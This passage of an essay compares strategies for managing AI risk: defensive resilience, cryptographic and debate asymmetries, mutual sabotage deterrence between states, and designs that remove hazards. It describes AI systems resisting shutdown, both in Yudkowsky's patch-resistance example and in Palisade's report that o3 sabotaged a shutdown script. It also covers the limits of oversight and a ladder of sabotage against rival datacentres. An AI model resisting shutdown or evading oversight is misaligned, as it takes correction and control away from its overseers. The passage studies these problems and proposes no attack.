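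Buterin (2025) applies his argument most directly to AI in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of the scenario's two endings, a superhuman AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

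Buterin lists the demanding assumptions that this reply depends on. Local authorities must run their own physical security without being controlled by the leading AI. The AI must be unable to hack into all of their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. He thinks each of these conditions is achievable, and that people can still influence how easily a leading AI could destroy everyone else.

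Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves. Some people who fear very destructive technologies think only universal surveillance can stop every possible attacker. Buterin answers that a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it for its own attack, but would gain much less from taking over an air filter.

The case for societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, does not depend on Buterin's views on central authority. Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as part of managing AI risk, alongside technical safeguards. Two of their findings help explain why. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability before release. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting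 for proof may leave people exposed.

Resilience eases this dilemma because many of its measures are useful even if the forecast is wrong. A hospital with tested backups and a way to work on paper can keep treating patients after an attack, whichever model the attackers used, and after a flood or a power cut. The backups still work if the dangerous model came from a company that never joined an agreement, or if its developer released it for anyone to download and can no longer recall it.

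The hospital benefits from its own backups, but other defences mostly benefit people who did not pay for them. A programmer who secures a free piece of software protects everyone who uses it. People usually spend too little on defences like this, so a plan to avoid one coordination failure can face another. Some defences can attract investors. In 2024, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours reported that Entrepreneur First, a company that helps founders start businesses, had run a programme for such defences. For the rest, Buterin proposes new ways of funding public goods. In one, jurors compare small sets of projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of others.

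This second coordination problem is milder than a race, where the other companies may feel forced to follow if one leaves an agreement to slow down. Countries that pay for more secure software get it even if another country refuses to pay.

### How defences can fail

Defensive tools can also help attackers. Criminals wear bulletproof vests, as Jervis noted, and in 1973 Egypt could attack Israel only because anti-aircraft weapons covered its troops. Even immovable defences can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, central European states would realise that France could no longer come to their aid. Someone who uses an AI to find security flaws can likewise repair them or exploit them.

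Jervis accepted that few weapons are purely defensive but thought people could still judge whether something was more useful for defence or attack. That seems right for many of the measures Buterin favours. A building's air filters protect the people inside and do almost nothing for an attacker. The case is weaker for general-purpose AI, which Buterin also wants defenders to have. He argues that developers with the same flaw-finding tools as attackers can use them before releasing their software, though he concedes that attackers would have an advantage while only they had the tools.

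A second objection is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a hostile AI has five ways to take control and can try each once, and the defence against each has a 95 per cent chance of holding. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five defences hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. With ten ways, it is about 60 per cent. A defending AI may also be at a disadvantage because it has to obey the law, while a rogue one can steal money and computing power.

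Adding layers of defence against the same attack makes it less likely to succeed. If an attack has to get through three layers that each fail a fifth of the time, and the layers fail independently, it succeeds in 0.2³ of cases, or 0.8 per cent. But a clever attacker will look for a weakness that the layers share. Buterin admits that his biological defences would not stop mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or killer drones the size of mosquitoes. He doubts that either would bring an AI a sudden and complete victory, and thinks that a good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter it from attacking.

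The size of the attacker's lead matters more than the number of domains. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a leader that is twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable. If more capable AIs grow at a faster rate, the gap widens. One simple model of this is

dx/dt = x², which gives x(t) = 1 / (1/x₀ − t),

where x is an AI's capability and x₀ is its starting value. Let the leader start at 1 and the follower at 0.9. By t = 0.9 the leader is about twice as capable as the follower, and by t = 0.99 it is about twelve times as capable. The second-strongest AI is then of little use as a defender. Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, and for this reason he opposes both an all-out race by American companies and a blanket hostility to open models.

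The objection he found most compelling was that there may not be enough time. Critics of his 2023 essay said his defences would be a fine plan if the world had fifty years, but it might have three years until AI matches people and another three until it far surpasses them. People dealt with smog and the hole in the ozone layer after living with them for years, but a hostile superhuman AI might not allow a second attempt.

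Road safety suggests that slow adoption is a serious worry. In 1980 Haddon reported that the American government had already spent more than twelve years in conflict over whether to require car makers to provide automatic crash protection. Even when every new car has a device, only a quarter of all cars have it after three years if owners replace one car in twelve each year. Buterin says that some of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timescale. He expects advanced AI to speed up the work, and it probably would speed up design and manufacturing, but budgets, permits and building owners could still delay installation.

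His other answer is to buy time. *d/acc* proposes making people legally liable for harm, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give those owners a reason to secure it. If that is not enough, he would require industrial AI hardware to stop unless three international bodies approved its operation every week. This would be meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He calls both measures temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later. The hardware scheme would also need countries to cooperate until the defences were in place, although unilateral defences are meant to make such cooperation unnecessary.

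## The case for asymmetric strategies

A state that can offset each dollar of a rival's forces with 50 cents stays ahead until the rival can spend more than twice as much. The aim of an asymmetric strategy is a much larger advantage, so that even a very rich attacker cannot overcome it. Cryptography is the clearest example, because anyone can calculate how much work each side has to do.

### Longer keys

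When two people encrypt messages with a shared secret key, an eavesdropper can try every possible key until one produces readable text. A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The standard American cipher of the late 1970s used 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found such a key in 56 hours. The current standard, AES, uses keys of at least 128 bits, and the 72 extra bits multiply the number of possible keys by about 5 × 10²¹. A machine that could try every 56-bit key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

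The user pays almost nothing for this. Going from 128 bits to 256 makes AES scramble each block of data 14 times instead of 10, which is 40 per cent more work, while the attacker's search becomes 3 × 10³⁸ times longer. (Cryptographers call a shared key "symmetric" because both ends use the same one. The word does not refer to the balance of costs.)

These figures hold only if the attacker can do no better than try keys one by one. That still seems roughly true of AES. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to find an attack on a reduced version of AES, but it does not break the full cipher.

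RSA, a system that lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, gains much less from each bit. An RSA key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Multiplying them is easy, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that checking a proposed factor takes a single division. Finding a factor is hard, but there are much faster ways than trying every candidate. With the best published method for large numbers, the general number field sieve, the work grows roughly as

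exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where N is the number to factor and ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula, going from 862 bits to 896 makes factoring only about 2.6 times harder. Adding the same 34 bits to a symmetric key would make the search 17 billion times longer. *New RSA number factored*, a blog post, puts an 862-bit RSA key on a par with a symmetric key of just 74 bits.

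Those two lengths are the records of September 2026. For more than six years, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, then factored one of 862 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the next record followed 16 days later. In *RSA-896* (2026), Weis published the factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of 30 such chips for a year. The formula gives a rough idea of what this means for other keys.

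| Key length in bits | Work to factor, relative to 896 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | 0.15 | Factored in February 2020 |
| 862 | 0.4 | Factored on 3 September 2026 |
| 896 | 1 | Factored on 19 September 2026 |
| 1,024 | 30 | Still found in older systems |
| 2,048 | 35 billion | About the minimum in normal use |

At the pace of Weis's run, factoring a 1,024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years, or a month for someone with 10,000 GPUs. A 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years. With ordinary arithmetic, the longer key makes decryption about eight times slower for its owner and factoring about a billion times slower for the attacker. The asymmetry exists at both lengths, but it now protects only people who have moved to the longer key. Attackers also keep improving. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents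 working with cryptographers found ways to reduce the computation needed both to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them.

A longer key may not help against a better mathematical idea. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another widely used method, is affected. The figure of a trillion GPU-years may therefore be far too high. Three American government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, saw no immediate and widespread threat but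 called for faster upgrades.

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers as well. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, remains confident in its post-quantum standards, but these need watching too. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematical structure that several of the standards use. The attack needs far more computing than older ones, so it threatens nobody today. But it implies that enlarging the keys in a certain way would add security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who assess such discoveries, recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace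 a broken scheme.

Replacing an encryption scheme does not protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. A medical record that must stay private for thirty years therefore needs encryption that will remain much harder to break than to use throughout that period.

### Tools that favour whoever is right

In his 2017 essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called a weapon symmetric if it works equally well for good people and bad ones. Violence is symmetric, and so is rhetoric, because a stirring speech can support any cause. People who rely on symmetric weapons win only if they happen to be stronger. Logical debate is asymmetric, because under the right conditions the side with the truth can produce better evidence. Encryption favours people hiding information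 over people looking for it, but it is symmetric in Alexander's sense because it protects a criminal's messages just as well as a hospital's records.

Alexander admitted that the right conditions are uncommon. Both sides must want to find the answer, and the process is slow, often changing one mind at a time. A televised argument between two politicians meets few of these conditions. His claim is therefore about carefully designed debate, which one AI safety proposal tries to create.

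### How two AI systems can debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei start from the problem that people may soon be unable to check an advanced AI's answers directly. They propose a game for two AI systems and a human judge. The judge asks a question, each system answers, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards the systems for winning.

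Suppose a manager asks whether a 400-page contract allows her to cancel an order. One AI system answers yes and quotes clause 12. Another answers no and quotes clause 31, which limits clause 12 to orders under $10,000. If her order is for $50,000 and the first system can't find an exception, she can settle the question by reading two clauses. Irving and his colleagues bet that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In this example, a false answer has to be consistent with the whole contract, while the honest system needs to find only one place where it isn't.

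They support the bet with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require. A judge who can make only quick calculations can solve few hard problems alone. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time. For example, if a game offers ten choices at each of twenty moves, there are 10²⁰ ways to play it. Someone can learn whether the first player can force a win by watching two perfect players play a single game, because they will show the best moves and the best replies.

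Their first experiment was much simpler. The judge was a program that received only six pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit. It was 89 per cent accurate when two debaters, one of them lying about the digit, chose the pixels, and 59 per cent accurate when the pixels were random. This showed that the game can work, but pixels, unlike arguments, can't be worded misleadingly, and real debaters don't play perfectly.

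### A false step that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano described the most serious theoretical difficulty in 2020, after experiments with human debaters, and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can offer a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate.

RSA provides an example. A dishonest debater could claim that a 2,048-bit product of two primes is itself prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a million ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. But it cannot identify the false statement without factoring the number, and a random guess will be right about once in a million tries. Here it can show the judge the quick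 test. Many other questions may have no such test, and then making the false argument takes little computation, while refuting it takes as much as breaking a code. The judge cannot just reject long arguments, because many true conclusions need them.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true and does not have to find the false one. The prover then chooses one of these claims and argues that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two systems break that claim down in the same way and repeat this until they reach something the judge can check.

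In a simplified case, an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the probabilities is badly wrong, which it cannot do without knowing which step is false.

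However, an honest prover with 100 true steps may face the same estimates. The method's guarantee therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps must not change the conclusion much. A claim with several separate lines of evidence can meet this condition, but one that depends on every step of a long argument may not. The new game makes some lies harder to defend but leaves some truths without a usable argument. It is unclear how many of the questions that matter in AI safety have true answers with this problem.

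Experiments with language models give debate moderate support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they could not read. Two AI models with access to the text argued for different answers and could quote from it. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 60 per cent without help to 88 per cent, and AI judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as one would expect if persuasion helps the honest side more.

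The hidden story may explain much of this success, because a quotation can settle a question about a text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker AI models as judges. Debate did better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters' only advantage was in reasoning. A judge overseeing a highly capable AI is likely to be in the second situation.

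### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Debate is meant to favour the truth, but an asymmetry can also arise because destroying something is often easier than protecting it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this to a state that tries to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Losing control of the AI would endanger everyone, and keeping control might let the state dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it is finished, and the state, expecting this, has a reason not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

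The case for asymmetric strategies depends on how hard a large project would be to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and the whole project might cost several hundred billion dollars. It would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could attack during construction or threaten something else the state values. A saboteur can choose from a range of increasingly drastic measures.

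| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read a developer's internal messages or hack its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disable a datacentre's cooling or a nearby power plant |
| Physical attack | Bomb the datacentre or its power supply |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

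The threat can deter rivals only if they can detect a dangerous project in time and both sides have a similar idea of which projects will provoke an attack. The victim of an attack must also be able to tell who did it, or it may strike back at the wrong country, and any conflict must stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, improve their cyberattacks so that they don't have to use missiles, and place large datacentres far from cities. They also want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules.

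Buterin wants defence to have the advantage over attack, but MAIM depends on datacentres staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues also favour formal understandings that states will not fortify their datacentres. This resembles the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so that each would stay vulnerable and neither would be tempted to strike first.

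### Would the threat work?

The most common criticism concerns visibility. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and notes two related objections: AI is digital and hard to detect, and much of the research takes place outside governments. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals who count chips and datacentres could miss a breakthrough in methods or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one.

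Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage is easy. They write that at most companies, a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja added that deterrence does not require perfect information. This is a fair reply for now, since a government that expects rivals to notice its project will probably hesitate. But under the same strategy, developers would also improve their security so that terrorists cannot steal advanced models. That would make it harder for rival governments to monitor the developers' work, unless inspections replaced spying.

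Even if a state could see a rival's AI progress, it would still have to decide when to attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI has no line as clear as a nuclear explosion. One candidate is the point at which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. But companies may automate research gradually, so they may not cross that line on any particular day. There may also be little time to respond. In an example from *Superintelligence Strategy*, automated research achieves ten years of progress in one. A rival that took a month to notice and decide would then be ten months behind. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that states would need to act well before such a process begins.

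Keeping sabotage secret can weaken its deterrent effect. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage because a saboteur can pass off damage as an ordinary failure. That may avoid a crisis, but a developer that blames a software bug will fix the problem and start again undeterred. A government might also blame an accidental failure on a rival and retaliate.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. If states believe that the first to build it can dominate the rest, they have an incentive to start a war to stop a competitor, especially one that cannot credibly promise to hold back. The proposed escalation ladder is meant to keep such a conflict below the level of missiles. But the state under attack also decides how far the conflict goes, and it may regard a disabled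 datacentre as an act of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think carefully designed deterrence measures might be better than racing, though their main hope is cooperation.

Sabotage also has to succeed repeatedly, because it may only delay a project, whereas nuclear retaliation could destroy a country. As with Buterin's defences, a single failure may be enough to defeat the strategy. If rivals have a 70 per cent chance of stopping each of three independent attempts, the builder has about a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

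Finally, sabotage is a symmetric weapon in Alexander's sense, because it works as well against a careful project as against a reckless one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attack if any rival considers a project an unacceptable risk, so the most suspicious government sets the limit for everyone. That may be acceptable if the aim is only to delay superintelligence, but it gives developers little reward for being safer than their competitors unless inspectors can prove the difference.

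### When both sides become more capable

An asymmetry is worth much more if it will survive progress on both sides. Suppose all computers become a thousand times faster. An attacker can then search for a symmetric key a thousand times faster, but adding ten bits to the key makes the search 1,024 times longer, and the user's faster computer easily handles the longer key. Faster machines therefore help the defender. A mathematical discovery, however, can remove the advantage altogether, and the defender's best protection is then to learn of it before attackers do and have a replacement ready.

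Debate is harder to assess. More capable systems should be better both at exposing lies and at constructing arguments whose flaws nobody can find, while the human judge stays the same. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how well weaker AI models could oversee stronger ones in four games. They estimated that with a gap of 400 points on the chess rating scale, at which the stronger player should take about ten points out of eleven, oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in the debate game and 9 to 14 per cent in the other three. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate seems to work better than some alternatives, but oversight that fails about half the time needs other safeguards as well.

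MAIM seems the least likely to last. It works best while advanced AI requires a few enormous datacentres that satellites can see and missiles can hit. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to continue for decades. They think AI development may one day need less computing power and be less centralised, and they suggest that AI inspectors could help then. Without inspections, rivals would have to watch thousands of ordinary datacentres, any one of which could be enough for a secret project.

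## The case for removing the problem instead of managing it

Long encryption keys, debates between AI systems and threats of sabotage all leave the danger in place. Defenders have to maintain their advantage for as long as the danger lasts, and a single discovery may end that advantage. A problem-dissolving strategy instead changes the design to remove the danger.

### Solving a problem and dissolving it

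The distinction between solving a problem and dissolving it comes from Russell Ackoff, an American management theorist. He helped establish operations research, which uses mathematics to improve decisions in organisations, but according to *Russell Ackoff* (Ramage and Shipp, 2020), he grew disillusioned with how narrow and technical the field had become. *Re-Creating the Corporation* (Ackoff, 1999) explains the distinction using a problem General Electric had in the 1950s.

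The company had to make every refrigerator in two versions, with the door hinged on the left or on the right. Demand for each varied between places and over time, so the company often had too many of one and too few of the other, and most customers would sooner switch brands than wait. For years the company ignored the problem, which Ackoff calls absolution. It then tried resolution, which aims for a result that is good enough, by asking its salesmen to forecast demand, but their forecasts were often badly wrong. Statisticians attempted a solution, meaning the best possible result, and their forecasts were better but still not accurate enough. Finally, the company dissolved the problem by developing a door that fits on either side, so nobody needed to forecast the mix any more. Customers also liked being able to switch the door round when they moved house.

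Ackoff also described a case in which the mirroring remedy, adding transport to a congested city, would have made things worse. In *Idealized Design* (Ackoff, 1993), he recalls telling a planner in Mexico City that all six of the city's transport plans would increase congestion, because new transport attracts more journeys than it can carry. He suggested moving part of the federal government to other cities and shortening the midday break, when many workers travelled home and back. The planner said neither was possible in Mexico. A new president soon began doing both, though on a smaller scale than Ackoff wanted.

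Another of Ackoff's examples is less convincing. Tenants of an office building complained about slow lifts, and engineers found no acceptable way to speed them up. A psychologist thought the trouble was boredom and suggested putting mirrors in the lobbies. The complaints stopped, and Ackoff counts the problem as dissolved. But the lifts were no faster and could still make tenants late for meetings. Anyone who says that a redesign has dissolved a safety problem has to show that it removed the harm as well as the complaints.

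### Eliminating a hazard instead of guarding against it

Haddon's ten strategies for reducing harm are not ranked by merit. Workplace safety specialists usually do rank their options, and the *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the American institute for occupational safety, puts eliminating the hazard first. The table applies the hierarchy's five levels to a print shop where solvent fumes harm the staff.

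| Level, from most to least preferred | Example |
|---|---|
| Elimination | Publish online and stop printing |
| Substitution | Use plant-based inks |
| Engineering controls | Install ventilation |
| Administrative controls | Limit each worker's hours at the press |
| Personal protective equipment | Give workers respirators |

The reason for the order is similar to Haddon's reason for preferring passive measures. Respirators work only if people wear them correctly every day, whereas removing a solvent protects people from it regardless of what they do. NIOSH adds that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to introduce into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest while people are still designing it. It also warns that a substitute may bring new risks.

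The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz made the same case for factories in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Three years earlier, an explosion had destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and killed 28 people. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that the plant converted only a little of its raw material, cyclohexane, on each pass and had to send the rest round again. If a reactor converts 5 per cent per pass, 20 tonnes must go through it for every tonne converted. The plant therefore held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure, and when a pipe failed, the liquid turned to vapour and exploded.

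The main cause was a badly engineered bypass pipe, and the obvious remedy was better engineering. Murphy and Ackroyd (2024) agree about the cause in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, but note that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable liquid. Holding less would also have limited the damage from any other leak, whether caused by corrosion, a dropped tool or a careless operator.

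Kletz called such designs inherently safer, and did not count passive safeguards among them. Fire insulation is passive because nobody has to switch it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A non-flammable material cannot burn whatever the crew does. Kletz admitted that industry had been slow to adopt inherently safer designs. One compact machine could halve the cost of distillation equipment, but the saving was small relative to the cost of a whole plant, and managers did not want to risk delays for it.

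Some hazards cannot be designed out. Dennis Hendershot, in the engineering magazine CEP (2012), gives the example of petrol, which is dangerous because it burns and useful for the same reason. *Risk Reduction Strategies* (Jensen, 2007) makes the same point about the teeth of a saw. A refinery can reduce the danger by keeping less petrol on site, but the petrol it sells still has to burn. Removing something people want may also create a worse problem. Ackoff said this of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which failed to stop drinking and created large-scale organised crime.

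### Do people overlook removal?

Elimination may often be best, but *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021), a paper in *Nature*, suggests that people often do not think of it. The researchers first gave 1,585 people eight tasks that they could complete by adding or removing things. In one, people had to make a pattern on a grid symmetrical. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* reports that 73 of 94 participants added squares, 18 removed them and 3 kept the number the same.

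These people may have considered removal and preferred to add, so a further experiment tested whether the idea had occurred to them. Participants saw a Lego roof resting on a single block at one corner of a pillar, above a small figure. They would earn a dollar for making the roof stable, minus 10 cents for each piece they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit on the pillar. Of the 98 people told only about the 10-cent charge, 40 did this, compared with 60 of the 99 who were also told that removing pieces was free. The reminder wasn't new information, because people in both groups already knew that removal was free when the researchers questioned them, as Gabrielle Adams explained in UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*. In other experiments, people distracted by a second task removed less.

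The researchers also counted the suggestions for improvement that an organisation's new leader had received. For every suggestion to remove something, there were eight to add something. This does not show that people overlooked removal, because they may have had good reasons to avoid it. Hal Arkes, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Science News that leaders make friends by adding people and money and make enemies by cutting them.

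Later results are mixed. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, repeated the grid and Lego tasks with 58 adults in Sweden and the United States. Participants added about as often as they removed on neutral grid patterns. In the Lego task, a bias toward adding appeared only when the researchers grouped people who both added and removed pieces with those who only added. Swedes were more likely than Americans to remove. A larger study, *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026), found a general preference for adding among more than 1,300 people. The preference was stronger in answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could matter to anyone who asks a language model for ideas.

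None of these experiments involved safety specialists. If specialists share the bias, it would favour mirroring, because when someone describes a problem as a lack of oversight or coordination, adding more seems the obvious remedy. The Lego result also suggests that asking explicitly what could be removed is an easy precaution.

### Why blocked behaviour comes back

In alignment research, the main argument for removing the problem is that managing bad behaviour one case at a time may never end. If designers forbid an AI system's preferred plan, it may choose the most similar plan they have not forbidden, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, called the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Patch resistance*, a page on Yudkowsky's co-founded website Arbital, calls a problem patch-resistant if simple fixes are likely to make it reappear somewhere else.

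Its main example is a shutdown button, a function the designers of an AI system write to turn it off. The system can change its own code, and it will achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, so it deletes the function. The designers then deduct a million points from its score for deleting or blocking the function. The system now lets the shutdown happen but first writes a program that starts it up again. When they also deduct a million points for running after a shutdown, it builds a separate program to pursue the goal while it is off.

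This pattern occurs because such a system picks the option x with the highest U(x) − P(x), where U(x) is the option's score for achieving the goal and P(x) is its total penalty. The example below shows the system's choices with invented scores.

| Option | No penalty | After the first penalty | After the second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the shutdown function | **100** | −999,900 | −999,900 |
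| Shut down, then restart | 99 | **99** | −999,901 |
| Shut down, but leave a helper program running | 98 | 98 | **98** |
| Shut down and stay off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The size of the penalty makes no difference to the last column. The system will stay off only after its designers have thought of every option that scores more than zero. They could list every move in noughts and crosses, but not everything a capable system might do in the real world. A more capable system also finds options its designers have never considered, so patches that work today may fail after an upgrade.

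A better remedy would remove the system's reason to resist shutdown. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong examined one in *Corrigibility* (2015). If the system receives 100 points as compensation for a shutdown, it gains nothing by deleting the shutdown function or restarting. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, which the designers need it to do, and it may build helpers that have no button.

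Arbital describes an older problem in AI that a redesign removed. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, which can also set it off. Researchers using logical rules had to write an exception for the earthquake, then more and more exceptions for other cases. Probabilistic models of cause and effect made these exceptions unnecessary. Suppose that on any night there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a burglary and a 1 in 4,000 chance of an earthquake, and that either one always triggers the alarm. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary is about 80 per cent. If the owner then hears that there was an earthquake, the model lowers that chance back to 1 in 1,000 without needing a special rule.

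Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted most of Yudkowsky's reasoning but thought that sensible people would not build a system that maximises a fixed score except where a list forbids it, because the design is so bad. Today's language models are rewarded during training but have no explicit score of this kind while in use. They can still resist a shutdown. In May 2025 the safety organisation Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow itself to be shut down. The model may have been trying to finish its task, which is also the motive in Yudkowsky's argument.

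### AI that only answers questions

The shutdown problem arises because the system has a goal and can act on it. Several researchers have therefore proposed building AI that lacks a goal, the ability to act on one, or both. One such proposal is an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) and warned that an oracle could still influence the world through its answers.

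Suppose a regulator asks an oracle for a bank's share price next week and publishes the answer. If the oracle predicts a collapse, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. An oracle scored on accuracy would then do well by predicting disasters. Armstrong later proposed scoring it only on answers that nobody sees. For a random 1 in 100 questions, a machine seals the answer until the week is over, then compares it with the real price. The oracle can't raise its score by influencing people, because the answers they read aren't scored. However, it learns from only 1 in 100 of its answers, and it predicts what would happen if nobody read them.

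Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that AI could remain a tool. For example, Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. An agent would also drive there. A driver can easily check a route, but a plan for a new drug could contain a harmful step that no user would notice, and this would happen more often as tools became more capable.

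Another objection is economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will beat tools because they can act without waiting for a person to approve each step, and can learn faster by choosing which experiments to run and which information to collect. A company that insisted on tools would lose business to one that used agents.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI services could together do everything people want from a superintelligent agent. Each service would have a limited task, a deadline and a budget. To design a bridge, one service could collect the requirements, others could propose designs, and another could test them against storms and heavy lorries before a person chose one. Other services would develop and test new ones, so the collection could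 keep improving without any single system having plans of its own. Drexler did not rule out agents whose tasks were limited.

Drexler's proposal fits how companies organise difficult work, and it shows that great ability does not logically require a single agent with long-term goals. Showing that the services will stay separate is harder. A bridge, for example, takes years to plan and build, and someone or something has to notice delays, change the schedule and settle conflicts between the services. A company could give that job to people, but giving it to an AI system with broad authority would save time and money. That system would be much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

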